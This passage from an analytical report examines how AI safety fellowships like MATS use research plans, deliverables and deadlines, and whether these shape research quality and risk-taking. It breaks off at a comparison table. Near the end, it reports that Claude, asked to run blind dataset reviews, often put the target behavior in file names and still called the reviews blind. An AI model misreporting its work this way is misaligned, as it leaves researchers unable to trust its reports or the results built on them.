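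Noise in scores and ratings can make a real connection look much weaker than it is. Suppose that the true correlation between plan quality and research quality is 0.5, that two reviewers' scores for the same plans correlate at 0.4, and that two mentors' ratings of the same fellows would correlate at 0.6. With one reviewer and one mentor per fellow, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.24. Averaging four reviewers' scores would raise it to about 0.33.

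Grant agencies have similar trouble. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes agreement between grant reviewers as typically modest across fields and countries. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarizes research on how well review scores predict results. In one of the larger studies, Lauer and colleagues (2015) analyzed 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another didn't, reviewers had ranked the first one higher only 52% of the time.

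Scores are sometimes more informative. Wang ranked 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected and found that those with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. But the reviewers read finished papers, which should be easier to judge than plans.

A third explanation is that MATS fellows are too similar. In winter 2026, 1,296 people completed applications and MATS took about 7% of them. Half of the fellows whom mentors then rated got between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, so a small difference of opinion could move someone a long way up or down the ranking. Similarly, MATS's coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but its correlations with mentor ratings among those admitted were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02. Coding presumably still matters for much of this research, but perhaps nearly everyone who got in could code well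 enough.

Wang cites a related warning from Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who argue that comparing scores with citations among funded grants alone isn't a valid test of the scores. The problem is less serious here because MATS scores fellows' plans whether or not they get an extension. MATS also only has to choose among fellows it has already admitted. If those fellows are too alike for the scores to separate them, their similarity would explain the low correlation but wouldn't make the scores more useful for choosing among them.

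### How good are the yardsticks?

The scores might predict good research that mentor ratings and publications don't capture. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation in the four mentor ratings for cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. Mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on the others. MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects each rating. The ratings can't show whether that explanation is correct or whether some fellows are better than others at all four qualities.

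The mentor ratings do contain some signal, though. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that reviewers' scores of applications explained 18% of the variation in mentor ratings among 59 fellows in cohort 9.0. There seem to have been four such scores, and four random numbers per fellow would explain about 7% in a group that small. The plan score has a correlation of 0.06 with mentor ratings, so it explains less than 1% of the variation, even though fellows wrote their plans after weeks of working on the project.

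The two measures may also not have been fully independent. If mentors in these cohorts took the plan into account, as MATS had told fellows to expect in summer 2024, that should have raised the correlation, so the low figures are a little more surprising.

Publications are a more objective measure, but they take time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 12 of the 87 winter 2026 fellows as having published. It says they had about six months to publish, but their closing symposium was on 28 March, only six weeks before the date on the site. The near-zero correlation for this cohort therefore means very little.

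The older cohorts are a fairer test. About 77% of fellows from 7.0 and 59% from 8.0 had published, including during what appear to be their extension phases, yet their correlations were no better. A high score could also have helped some 8.0 fellows get an extension, and the extra time to write would have raised the correlation. But much of the plan is about making a catastrophe less likely, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

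### What does this mean for extensions?

In summer 2025, the plan score was one of the main criteria for an extension. That cohort's plan scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with mentor ratings, so fellows in the bottom fifth for plan scores would have mentor ratings only about 0.2 points out of 10 below everyone else's. The score was a very poor way for MATS to identify the fellows whom mentors thought weakest, if that was its purpose.

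However, MATS already has the mentors' opinions, and a second measure that always agreed with them would add no information. Low agreement could be a good sign if reviewers notice weaknesses that mentors miss, perhaps because mentors like their own research topics too much. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* recommends deciding whether the winter 2026 rubric was meant to measure something different from mentors' judgments or came to do so by accident.

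To justify the score, MATS would need to show that two reviewers tend to give the same plan similar scores and that the scores predict something valuable. Good intentions wouldn't be enough, because random numbers would also disagree with mentors. MATS could test the score by giving a sample of old plans to new reviewers and asking experts who haven't seen the plans to judge the finished research. Without that evidence, there is little reason to let a difference of a few points decide who gets another 6 to 12 months of funding.

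### A useless score doesn't make the plan useless

The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function", but not as a substitute for mentors' assessments. Writing a plan can help fellows even if its score doesn't predict how good their research will be, because the correlations only compare fellows who all wrote plans. Suppose writing one saves every fellow 20 hours by getting them to drop a pointless experiment. Their ranking wouldn't change, so the correlation could still be zero.

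The plan's cutoff for the pilot would be just as useful to the fellow in the invented study of shopping assistants if a reviewer had scored the plan 60 points instead of 77.

A high correlation between plan scores and research quality wouldn't prove that writing a plan helps. Capable fellows might write good plans and do good research, and their research might be just as good if nobody had asked them for a plan.

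To test whether writing a plan improves fellows' research, MATS could randomly assign half of a cohort to write plans in week five while the other half spent those 5 to 8 hours on their research. Everyone would keep their usual meetings with mentors and research managers, and extension decisions would have to ignore the plans. Six months later, readers who didn't know who had written a plan would judge each project's results. Staff could also record how much time fellows had spent on experiments they later dropped.

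With 120 fellows per cohort, MATS would need about three cohorts to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, which would move an average fellow from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. One cohort would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.5, but a day's writing seems unlikely to help that much. Because teammates work on the same project, MATS would have to assign whole teams together, so the trial would need somewhat more fellows.

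## Do deliverables push fellows toward quick, presentable results?

The worry about deliverables is mostly about what fellows do before they hand anything in. Fellows know when the program ends and that funders and employers will judge them largely on work they can see, so they choose a project that will probably produce something visible by then, even when another would matter much more if it worked. Near the end, they also have to choose which results to present and how.

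The last choice can do damage even when the project is good. Suppose a fellow analyzes the same experiment in ten independent ways, and each has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A fellow with a poster due soon might present only a significant result and leave out the other analyses.

In *leogao's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, the researcher leogao gives two more reasons to distrust a striking result. A surprising finding in your own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise, leogao writes, and most techniques look good only against a weak baseline (the simpler method a researcher compares them with). Looking for bugs and building a stronger baseline take time and tend to make the result less exciting, so a fellow who gets a surprising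 result in week 11 has two reasons to skip them.

### A safe project and a risky one

Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks and must choose between two projects. The safe one has a 90% chance of a modest result, such as showing that a known finding also holds for newer models. The risky one has a 10% chance of a large result, such as a method that many other researchers will use, and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Suppose also that a modest result is worth 1 unit to the field and a large one is worth 20.

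The safe project is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units on average and the risky one 0.1 × 20 = 2. A fellow who cared only about progress in the field would choose the risky project.

Now suppose a fellow scores 1 for finishing any product by week 12 and 0 otherwise. The safe project has an expected score of 0.9 and the risky one 0.1, so the safe one is the better choice. Even if judges gave three times as much credit for a large result, the risky project's expected score would be only 0.3.

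A deadline can make the safe project the better choice even if the judges recognize the full value of a large result, because large results may take longer. If the risky project has a 10% chance of success overall but only a 3% chance of succeeding by week 12, it is worth 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 at the deadline, less than the safe one.

What the program accepts as finished matters as much as the deadline. If the program accepts write-ups of eight of every nine failed attempts, the risky project also has a 90% chance of ending in a finished product. The requirement then no longer favors the safe project, though an employer might still prefer a success.

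The fellow and the field also face different risks. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026), which collected the projects and mentor streams that four fellowships listed publicly, describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". If a program bet on 100 fellows with independent projects, each with a 90% chance of failing, at least one project would almost certainly succeed, but each fellow would still have a 90% chance of leaving with nothing.

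A short pilot can reduce this conflict. Suppose all 100 fellows start with the risky project, and three weeks of work reveals 60 of the 90 failures without ruling out any successes. Those 60 fellows switch to the safe project, and 70% of them finish it in the remaining nine weeks.

| What 100 fellows do | Finished products | Large results | Value to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the safe project | 90 | 0 | 90 |
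| All choose the risky project | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| All try the risky project for three weeks, then some switch | 52 | 10 | 242 |

The third policy produces the most value, but a program that reported only its completion rate would look much worse for adopting it.

These conclusions depend on the invented numbers. With a large result worth 20 units, the risky project is better for the field only if its chance of success is above 4.5%. An experienced researcher may be able to tell an idea with a 10% chance of success from one with a 1% chance, but a newcomer often can't. The risky projects that a deadline keeps newcomers from trying might therefore be mostly hopeless.

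### What critics see at MATS

The clearest version of the complaint comes from a MATS mentor. Kidd (2025) argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations and training programs. In the LessWrong discussion that followed, several commenters criticized the kind of research that MATS encourages.

The mentor had walked around MATS's latest poster session and thought a large majority of the projects were "shallow". They accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but saw few projects even heading in that direction. The one exception they named was Tom Ringstrom, though they thought his core assumptions were wrong. The mentor wanted more people to try to understand how intelligence works, even if some failed.

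The mentor thought career incentives pushed fellows toward quick, presentable results more than milestones did. Legible projects help fellows' careers most, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. For their latest group, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to "just sit around and think" without feeling much internal pressure to produce something legible. The mentor didn't yet know how this would turn out.

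The mentor was very probably Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The commenter mentions a 2017 internship with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, and Evans's personal website, *Owain Evans*, lists Ngo among past mentees, though under 2018. MATS's *Richard Ngo* describes a stream of "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory" work, for which Ngo selects mainly for clarity of reasoning.

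Ngo's fellows do get some structure. Ngo planned to spend about two days a week with them in person, available for discussion and brainstorming, far more than MATS's usual minimum of an hour. That much contact could serve some of the purpose of a written milestone, because regular questioning would probably expose a confused argument. Few mentors with full-time jobs could offer that much time.

The mentor's own internship is weak evidence that open-ended thinking helps. They spent the three months mostly thinking about AI safety, wrote some blog posts and produced nothing particularly legible. They believe this nudged them toward deeper thinking later, but admit it's hard to assign credit. Selection also weakens the evidence, because people who spent three months thinking, had nothing to show for it and left the field don't become MATS mentors.

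Another commenter's experience suggests that the choice of projects narrows before the program starts. This person was new to AI, had no doctorate or coding skills, and had great difficulty finding a MATS mentor with room for someone who wanted to think, write and take criticism until they had an idea worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses, so dropping the research plan or the poster session wouldn't have helped this applicant.

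A commenter called Jeremy was harsher, arguing that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem because they switch to easier but ultimately useless ones. Jeremy thought MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision, and that one of the mentors seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a researcher. Jeremy later called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered and said it supports good research overall, but still disagreed with its priorities.

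A commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* sees a "streetlighting" effect at MATS, in which people search where the light is good rather than where the answer is likely to be. By their rough count, a recent track on agency had five mentors, of whom two worked on AI agents, one mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, and only two on the basic principles of agency. The commenter recalled about six mentors working on those principles in an early cohort, when MATS had fewer mentors overall.

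These figures come from memory and cover one small area, but Kidd also describes a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. Kidd says more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". If that is right, much of the shallow work the mentor saw could come from how MATS chooses mentors and how those mentors choose fellows. Deliverables might also contribute, but nobody in the discussion separated their effect from that of selection.

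### How strong is the pressure?

One commenter suspected that fellows skip strategy workshops because they have to compete for extension funding. Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 75% of all fellows in its latest program into the six-month extension, so the pressure might not be large. Somebody then asked what share had applied, but that doesn't matter much because MATS turned down at most a quarter of the cohort.

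Competition outside the program is harsher. Kidd reports that MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Applicants who get in have probably already learned to collect visible achievements. Fellows then face similar competition for jobs, and many see their publication record as an obstacle.

The formal requirements at MATS are small by comparison. MATS estimates that the research plan and a closing talk together make up no more than 3% of the program, and it writes in the instructions for the plan that the plan "should not get in the way of conducting research". MATS also lists literature reviews and policy memos as acceptable activities and outputs.

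A MATS poster takes only a few hours to write, but it can affect the rest of the program if a fellow chooses a project with the poster in mind. However, a fellow who expected to apply for jobs in September would have much the same reason to choose a safe project even if there were no poster session. LASR Labs, where teams must submit a paper, seems a better place to look for an effect of the requirement itself.

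Mentors can also leave room for exploration within the usual schedule. In winter 2026, fellows on a MATS team led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud spent about 5 of their 12 weeks running small experiments and looking for a project they were excited about. One fellow thought most other teams spent two weeks or less on this. The whole cohort had the same closing event, so its date alone can't explain the difference.

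### The case for making fellows finish

The main argument for a modest, finished project is that it lets a beginner practice every part of research. The fellow has to choose a question, run the experiment, find out why it doesn't work, decide what the results support and defend that conclusion to other people. Someone who spends 12 weeks on an idea that never produces data learns a lot about the first two parts and little about the rest. In the same discussion, Kidd wrote that research is best learned by doing.

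Leogao writes that, for people who already have good research intuitions, the most productive state is to run experiments that satisfy their curiosity and convince them that something is true, without thinking at all about what will go into the paper. This seems to support the critics, but the advice could be excellent for a PIBBSS fellow with a doctorate and poor for an undergraduate at SPAR. Leogao also warns that a good idea can take many tries before it works, which is a problem for anyone with only 12 weeks.

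Finished work also helps people find jobs. According to MATS, most continued projects in the stream led mainly by Anthropic researchers end in a paper, and people in the stream often go on to long-term positions at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. The stream also selects strong applicants and introduces them to possible employers, so the papers may be only part of the reason. Still, even a modest paper could lead to years of better research if it gets its author hired.

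This can change the answer in the example. Suppose any finished project adds 2 units of value by helping its author stay in the field. The safe project is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units and the risky one 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. If the main purpose of a fellowship is to train and place new researchers, choosing the safe project may be right for the field as well as for the fellow.

Writing can also improve the research by exposing ideas that are still vague, such as the idea of a model "hiding" a commission. A private memo might do this just as well as a public paper, but many people put off writing a memo that nobody is waiting for.

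Some exploration can also wait until after the main program. Sara Price, who took part in MATS's spring 2024 extension, told MATS that the extension was the program's most valuable part because it gave fellows more time to explore independently and collaborate across streams. A fellow could finish a modest project in the first ten weeks and take a bigger risk in the next six months. But a fellow who starts with a safe project may spend the extension turning it into a paper.

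### Why rewarding early success can discourage exploration

The economist Gustavo Manso modeled this kind of choice in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). A researcher works for two periods and can use either a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one with an uncertain chance. The new method looks worse at first, but trying it reveals whether it is worth using again.

A hypothetical example shows why the second period matters. The familiar method works 50% of the time. The researcher gives the new one a 40% chance of working, but would raise that to 90% if it worked once.

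- **One period:** the familiar method is better, with 0.5 expected successes against 0.4.
- **Two periods, familiar method throughout:** the researcher expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success.
- **Two periods, new method first:** the researcher expects 0.4 successes in the first period. If the new method works, they use it again, which adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it fails, they return to the familiar one, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total is 1.06.

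A bonus for early success gives a researcher a reason to use the familiar method. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success. The researcher also has to believe they will still have a job later.

A fellowship without an extension resembles the one-period case. At MATS, the main program could serve as the first period and the extension as the second. It bases extensions on mentors' endorsements and on plans that fellows write before they have most of their results, so a fellow can keep their funding even if an experiment fails. This is fairly close to Manso's contract, if mentors will endorse someone whose good idea didn't work. A program that requires every team to submit a paper by week 13 is much further from it.

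Florian Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, described in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could keep adjusting a known strategy or look for a better one, such as by moving the stand. Some earned a fixed wage, some a share of profits from all 20 periods, and some a share from only the last 10. Those paid only for the later periods explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy. The threat of early dismissal weakened this effect.

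Ederer and Manso assigned the payment schemes at random, so differences in talent can't easily explain the result. Participants also responded to the incentives in much less than three months. But they could try a new location and see the profits at once, whereas a fellow may need weeks to find out whether an idea is good.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, which compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Those who lose their appointment get a further period of reduced funding. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three to five years, support a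 project defined in advance and are harder to renew if the project fails.

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly relied on NIH funding. They weighted the prize winners to resemble the institute's appointees before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

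They estimated that the institute's program increased a scientist's publications by 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The investigators also produced about 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Scientists taking bigger risks would explain the increase in both hits and flops better than the institute simply having picked better scientists.

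However, the institute's committees chose investigators for their promise and may have noticed things that don't appear in publication records. The appointments also bring money and prestige. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from tolerance of failure.

The comparison with fellowships is even looser. A three-year NIH grant, the stricter kind of funding in the study, lasts 13 times as long as a 12-week fellowship. The scientists already ran laboratories and had some skill at choosing ambitious questions, while many fellows are working on their first safety project. With the same freedom for 12 weeks, most fellows might not have time to recover from a first failure. The study is more relevant to extensions and to the years afterwards, when former fellows need funders who will support a second attempt.

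### Racing and quality

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a different time pressure, the risk that somebody else will publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The database is unusually useful for this because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how closely the structure fits the experimental data.

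Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The more promising structures drew more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among research groups whose members had less to gain from publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that later work to improve the rushed structures has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

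That difference between groups suggests that rewards, and not just the difficulty of promising proteins, affected quality. A fellowship deadline could have a similar effect by discouraging fellows from spending another week on checking. But a race also affects which team gets credit, whereas a program can extend its deadline without anyone losing priority. Fellows in fast-moving areas may face both pressures, so removing the program's deadline might not slow them down much.

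Structural biologists also knew what they were trying to produce, and Hill and Stein could measure its quality. A fellow who rushes may do worse work in ways that no database records, such as choosing a question that is easy to answer because it doesn't matter.

### What does a finished paper show now?

A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author could carry out and explain research, but AI has made it weaker evidence. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it is now much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the previous two conferences.

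The committee still allows authors and reviewers to use AI. It limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions under the authors' names, and requires a video for each paper of an author explaining it. Publishing the submissions puts authors' reputations at stake, and the video makes it harder to submit a paper that none of its authors can explain. An author could still read an AI-written script, so live questions would be a better test.

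Fellowships already include live questioning. At a MATS poster session, one visitor may ask a fellow why they chose a baseline, and another may ask what they would do if the result turned out to be a bug. An AI model may have made the poster in ten minutes, but the fellow still has to answer the questions. This makes the closing presentation more valuable as evidence of a fellow's ability than it was in 2023, provided that visitors ask difficult questions and someone records what they learn.

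A fellow can now have a model draft a plan with a plausible threat model, theory of change and timeline, and submit it with a few edits. Reviewers might not notice, and the fellow would lose most of the benefit of writing the plan. A mentor could ask the fellow to explain, without notes, what result would make them abandon the project.

AI can also hide weaknesses in the research itself. One fellow in MATS's winter 2026 cohort often asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to have other copies of itself review datasets without knowing what behavior each dataset was meant to show. Claude frequently put the behavior's name in the file name and then reported that the review was blind. A paper describing that procedure would look careful unless someone checked the files.

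Faster writing and coding could nevertheless make risky projects more attractive. If a write-up takes two days instead of two weeks, a fellow has eight more working days for experiments and can wait longer before giving up on a difficult idea. A modest paper also impresses employers less once nearly everyone can produce one. Kidd expects that, as AI takes over or supplements more of the work of running experiments, mentors may again look for fellows who understand AI safety strategy well. But fellows could also respond by producing three modest papers instead of one, as some researchers seem to be doing, judging by the number of STOC submissions.

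None of the six fellowships compared earlier appears to have publicly changed its deliverables because of AI writing. Anthropic no longer aims for a paper from each fellow, but it didn't give AI writing as the reason. MATS changed its budget instead, planning to double each fellow's computing money from $1,000 to $2,000 a week for summer 2026, partly to encourage more ambitious projects. The extra money makes larger experiments possible, but a fellow who wants a safe result can also use it to run a modest experiment on more models.

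## What happens when a program requires little or nothing?

If required outputs push fellows toward low-risk projects, dropping the requirements should free some of them to try harder ones. Refine, Dovetail and AFFINE each had few or no such requirements, in subjects where results come slowly. The Moonshot Alignment Program was at least as ambitious but planned milestones for almost every week. All four were first attempts without a comparison group, so the organizers' explanations matter as much as the results.

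### Refine: 25 posts and no new agendas

Adam Shimi ran the Refine program from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shimi thought that no existing approach would solve the whole problem, and that other programs mostly trained people to work on their mentors' ideas. He wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Its five participants spent about two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how to do alignment research, then ten weeks coming up with ideas, getting feedback and writing.

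Refine participants didn't have to write a paper. Their main deadline was a recurring "blog post day", when they tried to write and publish something. The second one produced fewer posts than the first, but according to *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* (2022), participants who didn't finish a post had still done interesting research while trying to write one, or had found exciting things to read. By the third, described in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), participants were mostly generating ideas, and the day served mainly to make them ask for feedback. Shimi left most of the work on legibility until October.

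The participants published about 25 posts, or five each. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) nevertheless scored the program 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

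Shimi's explanation is mostly about recruitment and teaching rather than deliverables. Refine advertised mainly in effective altruism and rationalist communities, so its applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or sociologist. All five participants also had room to improve in at least one trait that independent research requires, such as generating their own ideas or coping with its emotional and material difficulties. During the program, they mostly discussed Shimi's own frameworks and got feedback on their ideas. Shimi later thought they should have begun with explicit exercises, an overview of existing research and a close examination of the flaws in their models of the problem. This is an argument for more structured teaching at the start of a program, not for stricter requirements on final output.

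Refine never ran again. Shimi thought that running it properly would take more effort, that MATS was already training people for similar work, and that Conjecture's own research was more neglected. The decision is therefore only weak evidence against the format.

In a later discussion, one commenter considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. They thought it harsh to count only genuinely new directions, because even an excellent program would rarely produce more than variations on existing approaches. They also agreed that Refine was clearly too short. Another commenter suggested a lower bar, that established researchers think the participants are well on their way to promising directions.

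Refine's cohort of five was also too small to judge the program by Shimi's measure. If one in five participants in such a program found a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Shimi knew of no figures from similar programs to compare with Refine's.

### Dovetail: 1,000 hours of mathematics

Alex Altair started Dovetail's fellowship in late 2024 with four fellows, one of whom had already worked on his AI Safety Camp project. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair (2025) reports that the fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total at $25 an hour. They averaged roughly 250 hours each, compared with 400 hours in a ten-week MATS cohort.

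In that time, the fellows wrote four explainers of existing research for people new to it, two posts with small original results, and two opinion posts. They wrote no papers because, in Altair's view, they had no results to put in one. They had spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, as Altair's AI Safety Camp team had before them.

Altair had seen comparable projects produce papers, but thought most of them were built around experiments. In three months, a team can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyze what happens. Even an unexpected result can make a coherent paper, whereas a mathematician whose proof fails may have nothing similar to report. Other projects had leaders, such as a professor who already ran a lab, with enough previous research to give someone else a small piece to work on.

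The subject was only one obstacle. Altair had not produced a result in three years of research and called the lack of papers at least partly "a skill issue on my part", since other people had managed similar work in three months. Altair had also let all four fellows choose the projects that interested them most. With four separate projects, the fellows collaborated less, and Altair found it harder to follow and help with their work. In hindsight, Altair thought some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project.

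Altair suspected that somebody else could have turned the group's material into papers, but that these would mostly have wasted readers' time. A paper requirement might therefore have produced papers without more results. However, Altair was open to the argument that aiming harder at papers would also lead to more results. For example, a fellow who has to state a theorem by a certain date might settle on definitions sooner, try the proof and find the gap while there is still time to fix it.

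### What another year produced

Altair extended the first fellowship by four months. The clearest later product is *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026), which came out in February 2026, about a year after the initial three months. Harwood and Faustino had both been fellows in the first group, and Faustino had spoken on a related problem in February 2025 (*Dovetail’s agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, 2025), so the paper probably grew out of the fellowship. It is less clear how much of the work took place during the extension.

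The paper measures how much you learn about an environment from knowing the best way to act in it. Suppose there are *n* possible situations and *m* actions in each. A policy picks one action for every situation, so there are *mⁿ* policies. For someone who knows nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be best, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favors one policy into an environment that favors another. Learning which policy is best therefore provides *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. With three situations and two actions, there are eight policies, so learning the best one provides 3 bits.

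The time this took seems to support Altair's view that theory doesn't fit into three months, but another Dovetail fellow was much faster. Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) is dated 4 February.

Cifuentes started from a published theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, which an outsider can recover by watching what the agent chooses. For example, an observer could ask the agent to take an action 100 times and bet on whether a particular outcome will happen at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first move shows which bet it has taken. If the outcome has a 30% chance, a good agent switches bets at about *k* = 30 as the observer raises *k*, which reveals the probability without the observer looking inside the agent. The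 original proof covered only agents that never act at random and can see their whole environment, and Cifuentes removed both restrictions.

Cifuentes produced a theorem in about three months, but could take the framework and much of the method from the earlier paper. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) had suggested adapting that paper's theorem as a possible project. Cifuentes also hoped to find a more general definition of a world model, a more open-ended problem that Cifuentes's paper does not try to solve.

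Cifuentes was also only one member of the cohort. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) lists seven closing talks, including an introduction to an existing field and a survey of known results about reward functions. So some theoretical projects, particularly those that extend a known theorem, fit into three months, but many of Dovetail's apparently still don't.

### Has AI made theory faster?

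Altair's explanation dates from early 2025, and mathematicians have become much faster since then. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that they were using AI to do in a day what once took weeks or months. In some cases, AI systems were stating a conjecture, proving it and checking the proof with little human help. The models have improved a great deal since that article.

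AI has changed what a fellow can attempt. In the first fellowship, Altair wanted to pay contractors to write up two theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, but decided it would be far too expensive. AI can now do much of this work. Fellows can also test a doubtful lemma in an afternoon, so they risk less time by starting with an ambitious version of the problem.

AI may speed up agent foundations less than other kinds of mathematics, because much of the work comes before there is anything to prove. Dovetail describes almost all its research ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that a fellow must first find suitable definitions for them. The organizers of AFFINE expect AI to keep improving fastest on well-specified problems with easily checked answers, and expect people who can find the right questions to become the bottleneck. If they are right, a fellow could prove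 five theorems in three months and still not know whether any of them captures what people mean by an agent.

MATS fellows already use AI for theoretical work. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post by a MATS extension fellow whose mentor was Richard Ngo, used "substantial AI assistance" to develop its mathematics. It describes how people can end up in bad situations through conflicts with their own future selves. The post appeared in October, more than six months after the cohort's main program ended, and followed an earlier post on a similar model. Even with AI, some exploratory projects continue well beyond three months. The post doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

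### AFFINE: a month with nothing due

AFFINE required even less than Refine or Dovetail. In 2026, it brought 30 people together for a month to think about the hardest parts of alignment and told them it wouldn't judge them on what they produced or how many concepts they learned.

The participants didn't believe this. According to the organizers, they tried to work out what AFFINE secretly wanted and do that instead. It eventually helped to tell them directly that the goal was ambitious theoretical work, with nothing empirical and nothing they could make much progress on within a month. So removing the deliverables wasn't enough to remove the pressure to impress someone.

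Participants could attend talks and workshops, meet mentors one-on-one, and give their own talks on "unconference" days. An app let them list topics they were willing to explain, and they learned more from each other than from the mentors. The organizers concluded that the schedule was still too full and that the best work happened around whiteboards. Next time they want fewer events but more guidance, including a clearer mission, an opening curriculum on the hard problems, and a mentor assigned to each participant. Shimi wanted something similar after Refine.

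It's hard to say whether AFFINE worked. Its organizers mention many filled whiteboards but no papers or new results, though they had asked for neither. On average, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people each. These are excellent ratings for a retreat, but people can enjoy a month of conversation and feel they understand a problem much better without making any progress on it. The organizers admit they can't measure whether participants thought freely, which was what they most wanted.

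A better test would be to look at the participants' research a year or two later. Someone would still have to work out how much of it was due to AFFINE, since people who choose to spend a month on alignment theory would probably have kept thinking about it anyway.

### Moonshot: plenty of milestones, few participants

The Moonshot Alignment Program planned more milestones than most of the fellowships compared earlier. AI-Plans announced it in *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* (2025) as a part-time program running from 2 August to 6 September. Teams were to look for ways of aligning AI that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

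In *How is the program structured*, the program's outline, each team reviews earlier work and drafts a plan in week 1. By the end of week 3, the team should have a working version and have tested it at increasing scale. It should then spend week 4 trying to break its own method and finish with a written summary and a poster in week 5. Participants are expected to work at least 10 hours a week, or at least 50 hours over the five weeks.

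*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports that only about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. The organizer blames a chaotic start that came two weeks late. AI-Plans had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, but only the organizer turned out to have both the knowledge and the time to write it. At 10 minutes each, 300 replies would take 50 hours, as much time as a participant was supposed to spend on the whole program. The organizer also lost several days to custom reviewing software that turned out to be slower than reviewing by hand.

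Some of the problems came from a lack of structure on the organizers' side, and requiring the teams to write a longer final report would not have fixed them. The research guides weren't ready in time because writing them took far more reading and mathematics than expected. The arrangements for mentors were vague, and the organizer later promised mentors clear template schedules.

The trouble with the guides also suggests that the schedule was unrealistic. The organizers hadn't managed to summarize the field before the program began, yet teams were meant to review earlier work, find something new to try and draft a plan in about 10 hours per person. Starting on time would have helped attendance, but the subject would have been just as hard.

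The organizer doesn't list any research from the 15 participants, so the results are almost no evidence on whether weekly milestones help ambitious research. The same group did better with narrower events. The organizer says its first hackathon on alignment evaluations was similarly disorganized, but the second went well. One participant in an AI-Plans hackathon that April says their team later developed its project into a paper accepted at an ICML workshop. The team may simply have been strong, but building an evaluation in a week and improving it afterwards is much more manageable than solving alignment in five weeks.

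### What was missing?

| Program | Time per participant | People | What it asked for | What came out |
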